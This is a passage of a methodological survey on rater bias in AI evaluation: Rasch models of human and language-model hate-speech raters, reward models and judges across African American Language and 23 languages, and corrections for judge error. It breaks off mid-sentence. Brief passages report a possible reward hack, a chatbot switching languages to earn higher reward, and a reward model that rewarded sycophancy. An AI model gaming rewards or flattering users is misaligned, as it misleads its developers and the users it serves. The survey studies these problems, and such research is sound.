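- $\theta_n$ is the object's score, such as how hateful a comment is.
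- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be worse to count as a call for killing than to count as an insult.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity. A higher value means that the rater needs more before choosing a higher category.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between two neighbouring categories, such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

A severe essay marker gives low marks. On a hate speech scale, where higher categories mean more hate, a severe rater flags less speech as hateful.

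Take a comment with a score of 1 and two yes-or-no questions, so that the threshold drops out. The chance of a yes is:

| | Rater with severity 0 | Rater with severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Insulting" (difficulty 0) | 73% | 50% |
| "Dehumanising" (difficulty 2) | 27% | 12% |

The comment is the same in all four cells.

The model can separate these effects only if the sets of comments that raters mark overlap. If one team marks only Reddit comments and another only tweets, harsher marks for tweets could come from the team or from the tweets. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) solved this in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* by giving each rater 6 comments from a shared reference set and 20 others spread across raters in a linked design.

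### When ordinary severity distorts a comparison

A rater who is equally severe towards every group creates no gap in scores between equally good objects, as long as the rater marks the same share of each group's objects. But suppose two AI systems write equally good summaries, and one of their two raters marks a point lower than the other. If the harsher rater marks 70% of the first system's summaries and 30% of the second's, the first system will average 0.4 points less.

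Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for this problem in OpenAI's data on news summaries, which 15 people had rated. A T5 model had the highest average rating among the trained models. After they adjusted for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback ranked above it and above the human-written summaries. The new order is tentative because they fitted a separate statistical model to each system's ratings, and scores from separate fits may not share a zero point. They couldn't estimate a single model that included the system as a further term.

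Automatic judges can mark everything, which solves the overlap problem, but their severity varies widely. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every mark doesn't change the correlation. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the marks by 133 points. A school that made this change between two year groups would see lower marks for the second group even if its essays were just as good.

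Eleven of those 12 judges marked more harshly than the human raters, but this doesn't hold for every task. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), the language model was more lenient than both the human raters and an older machine-learning system.

### Adding the group

The standard model gives each rater one severity for everything. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently. To test for that, the analyst adds an interaction between the rater and the group $m$:

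$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k + \beta_{jm}).$$

If $\beta_{jm}$ differs between groups, the rater gives different marks to equally good or equally hateful objects. Psychologists call this differential rater functioning, the counterpart of uniform DIF with a rater in place of a test question. The groups might be defined by the people a comment is about, the dialect of an essay, or the developer of the model that wrote an answer, as when a judge model overrates answers from its own family.

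Suppose $\beta_{jm}$ is 0.4 for comments about one group. The odds ratio is $e^{0.4} = 1.49$, so the rater's odds of choosing the higher category are divided by 1.49. For the severe rater in the table, the chance of calling the comment insulting falls from 50% to 40%. With this sign convention, an odds ratio above 1 means a higher threshold for flagging, and one below 1 means a lower one. Judged by size alone, an odds ratio between 0.65 and 1.53 would be in class A, the mildest ETS class for DIF.

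Because the model also contains $\alpha_j$, the interaction measures a departure from the rater's own average. A rater who flags comments about every group too readily has a low severity and no interactions.

Differences in quality between groups can also look like differential rater functioning. Sunkavalli sorted English essays by one trained rater's marks and compared the automatic judges with a second rater, so that errors in the first rater's marks would not distort the result. On two of four sets of essays, all 11 judges became harsher, relative to the second rater, as the essays got better. The pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth. Where judges do become harsher on better essays, a group that writes better essays will seem to face a harsher judge, even if the judge has no information about the writers.

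### Nine language models on a human hate speech scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the model to language models that rate hate speech. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Kennedy and colleagues built from 50,070 comments on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. For the corpus, 11,143 American crowd workers answered ten questions about the comments, covering topics from sentiment and respectfulness to calls for violence or genocide.

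Nine language models answered the same ten questions. Sachdeva and Boudol first estimated every comment's score and every question's difficulty from the human ratings alone. They then fixed those values and estimated only the language models' severities and category thresholds, which puts the language models on the human scale. By contrast, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate statistical models to human and automatic raters of summaries, which gives each kind of rater its own scale.

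On 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, all nine models were more likely to flag content than the median human. Their severities, where a lower value means a greater tendency to flag, ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories were therefore about three times those of GPT-5.4. In a larger set of 33 models, those with higher scores on a general capability index tended to have higher severities, which put them closer to the humans (r = 0.52).

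Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the genocide question came first, four of the nine models, those with the lowest capability scores, became significantly less likely to flag, with odds ratios from 1.31 to 1.84.

The next test was whether severity changed with the question. Of 90 interactions between nine models and ten questions, 30 were significant. All nine models were more likely than expected to say that a comment contained hate speech, but they were generally less likely to call one dehumanising, violent or genocidal. For example, 65% of people thought that a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally, but apply the hate speech label to almost any negative language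 near a mention of an identity group.

The test of group differences used 5,990 comments on which at least three-quarters of the human raters agreed about who the target was. Crossing 14 target groups with nine models gave 126 interactions, of which 82 were significant.

| Comments about | Odds ratios | Compared with the human scale |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Below 1 for all nine models | Readier to flag |
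| Jewish people | Below 1 for most models | Mostly readier to flag |
| Gay people | Generally above 1 | Mostly slower to flag |
| Black people | Generally above 1 for the more capable models, below 1 for all the less capable ones | Split |

Results are marked as significant starting at p < 0.1. Chance alone would produce about 9 such results among the 90 and 13 among the 126, but the actual counts are much higher. A joint test of the target-group interactions gave a chi-square of 2,723 on 135 degrees of freedom. That test treats a model's ten answers about a comment as independent, although they probably reflect the same overall impression of it. But even if the ten answers counted as only one, the chi-square would be about 272, well above the 5% threshold of about 163.

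The number of significant results is a poor guide to their size. The tests for single interactions had between 529 and 7,959 degrees of freedom. With 8,000 yes-or-no ratings, 20% of them positive, an odds ratio of only 1.05 would reach p < 0.1. Some of the 82 interactions could therefore be far too small for ETS to worry about.

The nine matching results for Muslims are also weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because they all rely on the same human scores. If the crowd workers underrated hostility towards Muslims, nine fair models would all have odds ratios below 1. An error in the human scores would move every model's odds ratio in the same direction, so it can't by itself explain the split in results for comments about Black people. At least some models must treat those comments differently from one another.

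Part of the pattern may come from the content of the comments. The models had a high threshold for recognising violence and genocide, whichever group was targeted. If comments about one group contain more threats, the models will seem to have a higher threshold for that group. Including the question interactions and the group interactions in the same statistical model would help to separate the effect of content from the effect of the target group.

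### Why agreement did not reveal disordered categories

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the model to the language models' ratings alone, keeping the original answer options. When a rating scale works, its thresholds rise in order, so "strongly agree" requires a higher level of the measured trait than "agree". The thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide followed no general order.

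For example, on a three-category scale with thresholds of −1 and 1, a rater facing a comment halfway between them chooses the middle category 58% of the time. If the thresholds are reversed, to 1 and −1, the rater chooses it only 16% of the time, and it is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. As hatefulness increases, the most likely answer goes straight from the bottom category to the top, so the scale works more like a yes-or-no question.

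Raters who all make the same jump will agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't rule out the jump. On the violence question, the language models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha measures how well raters agree, while the thresholds show how each category relates to the comment's overall score. The questions themselves may be part of the cause, since the human ratings also worked better after researchers reduced the answers to these three questions to yes or no.

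High agreement can also hide a shift in severity. The language models agreed with each other far more than people did on whether a comment contained hate speech (0.86 against 0.66), yet this was the question where all nine were more likely than expected to answer yes. It was also where they matched the typical human answer least well.

### A study that found no group differences

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, asked whether a language model's labels match those of some groups of annotators better than others. The groups are the people who label the comments, not the people the comments are about.

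They took 1,000 labels from each of three data sets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech about Brexit. GPT-OSS 120B, which was also one of Sachdeva and Boudol's nine models, labelled the same texts under three prompts. They counted an error whenever the model's yes-or-no label differed from the individual annotator's. They tested whether error rates varied with the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, nationality or, for the Brexit tweets, whether the annotators were Muslim immigrants.

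None of the 21 tests was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The paper's table lists 24 tests, but the smallest p-value was 0.031, so the result is the same with either count. The largest gap was in the sarcasm data, where the error rate with a prompt that included examples was 38% for Black evaluators and between 23% and 30% for the other ethnic groups (p = 0.16).

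This result is too imprecise to rule out a serious difference. Black evaluators provided 117 labels and white evaluators provided 746. The error rate for white evaluators was 28%. If the observed rates were the true rates, a direct comparison of the two groups would detect the difference about 60% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 20% of the time after the correction. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 345 labels per group without the correction and 660 with it. On the other hand, the largest of many observed gaps is probably an overestimate.

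### Equal error rates and unequal severity

More data would not solve a second problem, which is that an error rate ignores direction. In the Brexit data, one group of annotators labelled 5% of tweets as hate speech and the other labelled 21%. Yet the model's error rates for the two groups were close, at 15% and 17% with the prompt that included examples. The following invented counts, based on the real label rates, show how this can happen:

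| Per 100 tweets | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators flag | 5 | 21 |
| Model flags | 16 | 16 |
| Only the model flags | 14 | 6 |
| Only the annotators flag | 3 | 11 |
| Error rate | 17% | 17% |

The model flags 11 more tweets than the first group and 5 fewer than the second, so its signed errors differ by 16 points even though its error rates are identical. In the real data, two of the three prompts gave the model no information about the annotator. Its label rate should therefore be about the same for both groups, and the signed errors should differ by about 16 points whatever that rate is. The model's severity relative to these annotators differs greatly between groups, and the test of error rates can't detect that difference.

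The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for shifts in a particular direction, after accounting for how hateful each comment was, with ten ratings per comment and a lenient threshold. Mehrotra and colleagues wanted to know where extra human labels would be most useful, so they tested for differences in the total number of disagreements, with one yes-or-no label per case and a strict threshold.

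### Whether human raters are a fair anchor

Human ratings also depend on who does the rating. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) tested the human annotators of the same hate speech corpus by fitting separate models to comments about Black people and comments about white people. When the target was Black, the odds of choosing a higher category were 1.42 times as high for the typical Black annotator and 0.97 times as high for the typical white annotator. Agreement statistics had not revealed this difference because agreement within each group was similar.

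These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the anchor depends on the annotators. If the share of Black annotators rose from 10% to 50% and the rest were white, the scores of comments about Black people would rise by about 0.15 relative to comments about white people. Every language model's odds ratio for comments about Black people would then rise by about 16% relative to its odds ratio for comments about white people. A model with an odds ratio of 0.95, which appears a little too quick to flag, could move to 1.10 and appear too slow even though its ratings were the same. Balancing the annotators by race would not remove this dependence, because their leanings also varied with politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation.

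Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling these differences bias, because there is no true answer to compare the annotators' ratings with. People from a targeted group may recognise an insult that others miss, and outsiders may mistake a reclaimed slur for an attack. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) likewise found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from other raters in several cases.

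The choice of anchor therefore depends on the construct. If a platform wants to know whether a comment breaks a written rule, it can use trained raters who apply that rule. If it wants to know whether a comment would hurt the people it is about, those people's ratings are more relevant than a general crowd's. An auditor who is unsure can build the scale separately from each group's ratings and see whether the result changes. An auditor can also study raters without treating anyone's labels as correct. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fits a separate Rasch model for each of eight target groups to estimate how readily each annotator flags comments about that group compared with other annotators.

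Mehrotra and colleagues preserve the disagreement among annotators by estimating a separate average for each group, using some human ratings to correct a language model's ratings. GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive annotators aged 50 and over found Reddit comments were off by at least 24 percentage points on average. With human labels, the error fell to about 5 points. Asking a model to answer as a member of the group was not a reliable substitute for human labels. On the same task, Claude Haiku 4.5's average error across groups was 5 points when the prompt included examples and 48 points when it described a persona.

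Comparisons between raters are less vulnerable to a biased anchor. When two language models rate the same comments, each comment's score appears in both models' equations and cancels out. If the models are equally likely to flag comments about Christians, but one is much more likely to flag comments about Muslims, no change to the human scale will remove that difference. Deciding which model is right still requires a standard for how hateful the comments are.

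## Reward models and judges across dialects and languages

Developers want a chatbot's answers to benefit its users, but they rarely measure that benefit. Reward models usually learn from annotators' choices between two answers, so the reward score is a proxy for annotators' preferences, which are themselves a proxy for benefit. Either proxy can be biased. Annotators may undervalue a helpful answer because of its dialect, and a reward model may predict preferences poorly in a language that its training data barely covered.

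Each kind of test examines only part of this chain:

| Test | Comparison | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | How often the answer that annotators preferred gets the higher score | From preference to score |
| Matched pairs | Scores for the same content in two dialects or languages | From content to score, without showing which link caused a gap |
| Outcome study | Annotators' preferences and what later happened to users | From benefit to preference |

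### Why preference training leaves the level of scores open

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The model assumes that

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

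where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

Now add an amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$:

$$\big(r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

The loss stays the same, and so does the order of the two answers. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt, so it could be 0 for every English prompt and 3 for every Hindi one:

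| | Better answer | Worse answer | Predicted preference for the better answer | Answers above a threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 0 | 88% | None |
| Hindi | 5 | 3 | 88% | Both |

Neither the training loss nor pairwise accuracy would change if the Hindi scores dropped by 3 points, and more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the drop. An intercept difference shared by all the indicators in a factor model cannot be detected for the same reason. The same network scores all the prompts, so the level of its Hindi scores depends on how it generalises from the rest of its training. A given reward model may not have such a shift, and finding out requires measuring it.

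*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses comparisons between answers to different prompts. Such comparisons could help put a reward model's scores for different languages on a common scale. For example, bilingual annotators could judge whether an English answer to an English question is better than a Hindi answer to a Hindi question. The common scale would then depend on those annotators judging both languages by the same standard.

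A shift matters whenever somebody uses the scores themselves, as when a safety filter blocks answers below a cut-off or a developer keeps the highest-scoring examples from a multilingual collection. It matters less when the scores train a chatbot. The standard method maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

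Adding $c(x)$ multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. In theory, the chatbot would learn the same Hindi answers with or without the shift.

Differences between answers to a single prompt do affect training. Suppose a dialect answer is better than a standard English answer by 1 on the scale of $r$, but annotators habitually favour standard English by 1.5. They will choose the standard answer 62% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. An auditor who checks the model against the same annotators will count this as a correct prediction. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that choices shaped by a consistent habit, such as a liking for familiar formats, can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and that without further assumptions, comparisons can't separate the quality of answers from annotators'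 habits and lapses of attention.

### Matched pairs and what they hold fixed

A matched-pair test keeps the content of a text and changes only the marker of the group. Economists have long used such tests to study discrimination, for example by sending employers identical job applications under different names. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, define the bias of a model $h$ as

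$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(T(X, m)) - h(T(X, f))\big],$$

where $T(X, m)$ and $T(X, f)$ are versions of the same application that present the applicant as a man and as a woman.

A gap between matched texts need not come from biased labels. Isley and colleagues took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then added an average of $b$ points to men's scores and took the same amount from women's. For a model that predicts the altered scores as well as its inputs allow, they prove that the matched-pair gap is

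$$\text{gap with the original scores} + 2b \times \text{change in the inferred chance that the applicant is male}.$$

The model's inputs were text embeddings of the applications, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. Gender was so clear from the embeddings that rewriting an application changed the inferred chance of a given gender by 91 percentage points, so the model learned nearly all of the added bias. But the first term was not zero, because a model trained on the original scores gave the male versions 0.67 points less. Gender was perhaps a proxy for something relevant that the embeddings did not capture. By the formula, a $b$ of about 0.37 would have cancelled this gap, and a model trained on biased labels would have passed the test.

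Dialects and languages are harder to test than names because a translator has to rewrite the whole text, and the translation may be clumsier than the original or hide a flaw in it. Checking that the meaning survives is not enough, because a text can score high on a measure of similar meaning and still look wrong. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a text-embedding model to compare tweets in African American English with versions that people had rewritten in standard English. The average similarity was 0.92, where 1 is the maximum. Standard English with some letters swapped at random had a higher similarity to the original, 0.96.

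### Reward models and African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), their preferred name for African American English. They started with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items in mainstream English. They translated the prompts and answers into AAL using one set of rules for grammar and another for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

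All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, or about 74 more items wrong out of 1,843, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that revealed the number when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" It reversed that ranking when the prompt and both answers were translated into AAL, which removed the "is" from the prompt.

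This test of the link from preference to score assumes that annotators would still prefer the same answer after translation. Earlier checks by AAL speakers give this assumption some support. The speakers accepted each grammar rule at least 91.4% of the time and rated texts with the pronunciation spellings 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer, for example, spells "upload" as "uploat". A reward model that had learned to penalize misspellings would give this answer a lower score even if it scored natural AAL fairly. A useful control would be mainstream English with as many unusual spellings.

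Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of matched texts, and here they could add 2,365 pairs written by people. Most began as tweets in AAL, which people had rewritten in mainstream English. The two collections gave very different results:

| | Machine-translated pairs | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that scored mainstream English higher | 17 | 6 |
| Reward models that scored AAL higher | 0 | 9 |
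| No significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Median gap in favour of mainstream English (standard deviations) | 0.65 | −0.05 |

The human-written texts are natural but a poor match for what reward models normally score. Most are social media posts instead of answers, and they have no prompts. Mire and colleagues therefore had to leave the prompt empty, and they give more weight to the machine-translated results.

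The direction of translation could also explain the difference. The mainstream text is the original in the machine-translated pairs, while the AAL text is the original in the human-written pairs. If reward models score any rewritten text a little lower, the machine-translated pairs will seem to show a bias against AAL and the human-written pairs a bias in its favour. One test would be to translate the AAL versions back into mainstream English, so that both texts in a pair had been translated.

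In a third experiment, which bears most directly on how a chatbot would learn to answer, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt in AAL and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream answers higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Because both answers respond to the same prompt, training on these scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English. However, the answers came from the same translation rules, so odd spelling may explain some of the gap. It is also unclear which dialect users would want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less appropriate to its role than one that used standard English.

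Yang found smaller and less consistent gaps. The experiment used ten reward models and reasoning problems from ReDial, a benchmark for which AAL speakers had rewritten standard English problems. Each problem came with its correct answer, and only the problem changed dialect:

| Type of problem | Average score in standard English minus AAL |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
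| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

No gap exceeded a quarter of a standard deviation. The sign of the gap also depended on the model's training. In one developer's models, the gap was +0.41 when the reward model started from the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 when it started from an instruction-tuned version.

These reversals are less surprising given the Bradley-Terry loss, because Yang compared one answer's scores across two prompts, and training doesn't directly limit that difference. The difference would matter if a threshold were applied to the scores, but it doesn't show that the reward models would rank answers to AAL questions badly. Mire and colleagues' results on accuracy and on the dialect of answers are more relevant to ranking.

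Yang also scored single words and word fragments that appeared in only one dialect's texts. Those from AAL, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those from standard English, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two groups differ in meaning, so this isn't a matched-pair test, but it suggests that low scores for particular AAL words don't explain the lower scores of longer AAL texts.

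### One threshold for 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of shift that preference training does not rule out. They used four reward models and four prompted judges to score the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its average score was −0.81. The judges' scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian.

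To see how this would affect a filter, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold at the median score for each reward model and type of question, and counted how many answers passed in each language. They then subtracted each language's average score and counted again.

| Type of question | Gap between the most and least accepted languages (points) | Gap after subtracting each language's average (points) |
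|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard (tempting but wrong answers) | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

On safety questions, one reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet the threshold accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Zhou and colleagues say the evaluators have accuracy above 90% but acceptance gaps of up to 43 points. This slightly overstates the contrast, although gaps did reach 34 points where accuracy was above 95%. Only one of the eight evaluators averaged more than 90% on chat and safety questions, and one reward model's accuracy on Hebrew chat questions was 56%. The 43-point gap comes from Chat-Hard, which the table of accuracies leaves out.

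Zhou and colleagues say that professionals translated every text, but Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who built the data set, say in *M-RewardBench* that they used Google Translate and then had people check the results and filter out bad items. Native speakers at first agreed with the original preference for 80% to 87% of the items they checked in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Agreement rose to 94% to 98% after a round of revision in which the researchers discussed disagreements with them. With a weaker translation system, reward models were 1 to 3 points less accurate.

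Bad translation might explain why Hindi scored higher than English, even though it would normally lower a text's score. Zhou and colleagues averaged scores for the rejected answers alone, and a rejected answer may deserve a higher score if translation makes its harmful instructions vaguer.

Using only rejected answers also makes it hard to tell a shift in all scores from a narrower gap between good and bad answers. Suppose a reward model gives good and bad answers 3 and −3 in English, but 2 and −2 in Hindi, because it distinguishes them with less confidence. It still ranks every pair correctly. Someone who compares only the bad answers will conclude that the model scores Hindi answers a point higher, and comparing only the good ones leads to the opposite conclusion.

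Some of the results fit this explanation. Scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. Reward model scores were highest in Greek and lowest in English. The difference between the two was about 1.5 standardised points on Chat-Hard and safety questions, where recognising a bad answer matters most, compared with 0.8 on ordinary chat and 0.5 on reasoning. Scoring the preferred answers as well would show how much of the difference is a general shift in scores.

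For a safety filter, the harm is about the same whatever the cause, because it comes from accepting bad answers, but the remedy depends on the cause. In the example, subtracting a point from the Hindi scores would give bad Hindi answers the same score as bad English ones. However, a good Hindi answer would then score 1 instead of the 3 it would get in English.

Subtracting each language's average reduced the acceptance gap by 61% on average, to 11.6 points. Much of the remaining gap could be chance, because there were only 100 answers per language for each type of question. By a rough calculation, chance alone would leave about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. The correction works only if the averages come from matched content. If a developer calculated them from ordinary traffic and Hindi answers really were worse, the correction would hide that difference in quality.

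Per-language thresholds also rely on software to identify the language, and that software can fail. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and 75% of those passed the English threshold instead of the intended 50%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are less certain, but the evidence is mixed. Languages that were harder for the underlying models to predict got higher scores overall. Within a single language, though, texts that were harder to predict often got lower scores on chat questions and higher ones on reasoning and safety.

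They also warn that a chatbot in training might learn to switch languages to earn a higher reward. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they translated the prompt and the answer together. A test would have to keep the prompt in one language and translate only the answer, as Mire and colleagues did with dialects.

### Judges in Chinese and in Finno-Ugric languages

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, ran a test of that kind on judges. The test used the 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two answers clearly follows an instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini, which was also one of the four judges, translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English.

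All four judges were most accurate in English. When the language changed, between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices changed. The changes went in both directions, so the share of changed choices is larger than the loss of accuracy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, about 9% of judgements went from right to wrong in Chinese and about 5% went from wrong to right.

Yin then showed the judges a correct English answer beside its Chinese translation. A judge with no preference for either language should call this a tie, and the judges did so 82% to 98% of the time. When they chose one, they picked the Chinese answer more often. So although the judges were worse at judging Chinese, they did not systematically favour English. An auditor who measured only accuracy might have assumed that they did.

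The translator was told to keep every mistake in the weaker answers, because correcting one would make the original label wrong. An automatic check flagged 19 items for signs such as missing text or changed numbers, and excluding them made little difference. The check would not detect a fluent translation that corrected an error.

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six language models write customer-support dialogues separately in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian instead of translating them. The models used the same settings in each language, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5 mini then marked 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal assumed that the ranking of the six models should stay the same if the judge works equally well in each language.

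The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report correlations close to zero between the Finno-Ugric languages and conclude that the judge's assessment breaks down. Their own table of average scores doesn't support this. Between any two of the three languages, at most one pair of the six models swaps places, which would give a rank correlation above 0.8. The order did change a great deal on another measure, which tested whether the judge could work out the original settings from the dialogue.

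Even a real change in the rankings could come from the models rather than the judge, because a model may write better Finnish than Estonian. Stable rankings don't rule out bias either. All six models got lower marks for grammar in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian. The judge may have been harsher in Estonian, or the Estonian may have been worse, and the rankings within each language would be the same either way. Three native speakers marked 100 of the Estonian dialogues, but there were no human marks for Finnish or Hungarian for comparison.

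The same problem limits what researchers can conclude from low agreement between languages. Chung and Freienthal cite work by Fu and Liu that found agreement of about 0.3 across 25 languages, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers can tell from this figure that judgements vary with the language, but not which language's judgements are better.

### From preference to benefit

None of these studies tests whether annotators' preferences track what helps users equally well across groups. Suppose annotators pick the more helpful answer for 80% of questions from mainstream English speakers and 65% of questions from speakers of African American Language. A reward model that predicts every choice correctly will rank the less helpful answer first for 20% of questions in the first group and 35% in the second.

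Checking the link between preferences and benefit requires data on user outcomes, such as whether their code ran, whether a student could later solve a similar problem, or whether someone with a worrying symptom saw a doctor. Researchers could randomly show users either the answer that annotators preferred or the one they rejected, using only pairs in which both answers are safe. If the preferred answers raise the success rate from 60% to 70% in one group but leave it at 60% in the other, the preferences are a worse guide to benefit in the second group.

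Detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 730 people for each kind of answer in each group, or nearly 3,000 in total. The quality gap between paired answers should be the same in both groups, because preferring the better of two nearly equal answers brings little benefit in either group. Asking users which answer they liked would be cheaper, but that would give another measure of preference, not a measure of benefit.

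Developers without outcome data can still find out which features of an answer the preferences reward. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model for this purpose. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Language models scored each answer on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The weights came from rankings that the same language models made by following the constitution, so the study did not test human annotators.

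One criterion was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The constitution discourages it, but the rankings by Gemma 3 12B gave it a positive weight. An ordinary reward model would have learned the same incentive, but it would not have been visible. When Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty, the trained models' ratings of a poem or an argument depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

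In a second experiment, the task was to recommend one of two jobs, and the researchers deliberately changed some of the preferences to favour the job that matched the stereotype for the person's gender. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also showed it in film recommendations. Those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The criteria could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which gender it favoured, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

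Isley and colleagues had applied the same idea to university admissions, using criteria such as coursework and work experience instead of text embeddings. Their models selected groups of students with smaller gender disparities and better scores.

Neither study covers dialects or languages, where the method would face an extra difficulty. A developer could add a criterion for whether an answer is in mainstream English, and a positive weight on it would suggest that annotators reward the dialect itself. But a language model also has to score the other criteria. If it marks equally clear answers lower for clarity when they are in AAL, the bias will enter through the weight on clarity, and the weight on mainstream English could be zero.

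## Automatic judges in comparisons between models or prompts

Evaluators often use an automatic judge to decide which of two AI models answers more questions correctly, or whether changing the prompt makes a model less truthful. The groups are then the models or prompts, and the question is whether the judge's errors differ between them.

### Youden's J and shared error rates

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, however many it accepts. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so an evaluator who uses one set of error rates for two models estimates the gap between them as

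$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the share of a model's answers that are correct and $p$ is the share the judge accepts. Sharing error rates across models lets the evaluator collect gold-standard labels for only one of them. But like any pooled correction, it widens a false gap, and it widens the gap more when $J$ is lower.

Suppose two models both answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of model A's correct answers and 80% of model B's, and it rejects 60% of the wrong answers from each. It therefore accepts 75% of A's answers and 68% of B's. Dividing by A's J of 0.5 increases this false gap from 7 points to 14. If the judge rejected only 30% of wrong answers, the false gap would still be 7 points, but A's J would be 0.2 and the "corrected" gap would be 35 points.

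In general, when an evaluator applies model B's error rates to model A, Fiedler shows that the error in A's estimated accuracy approaches

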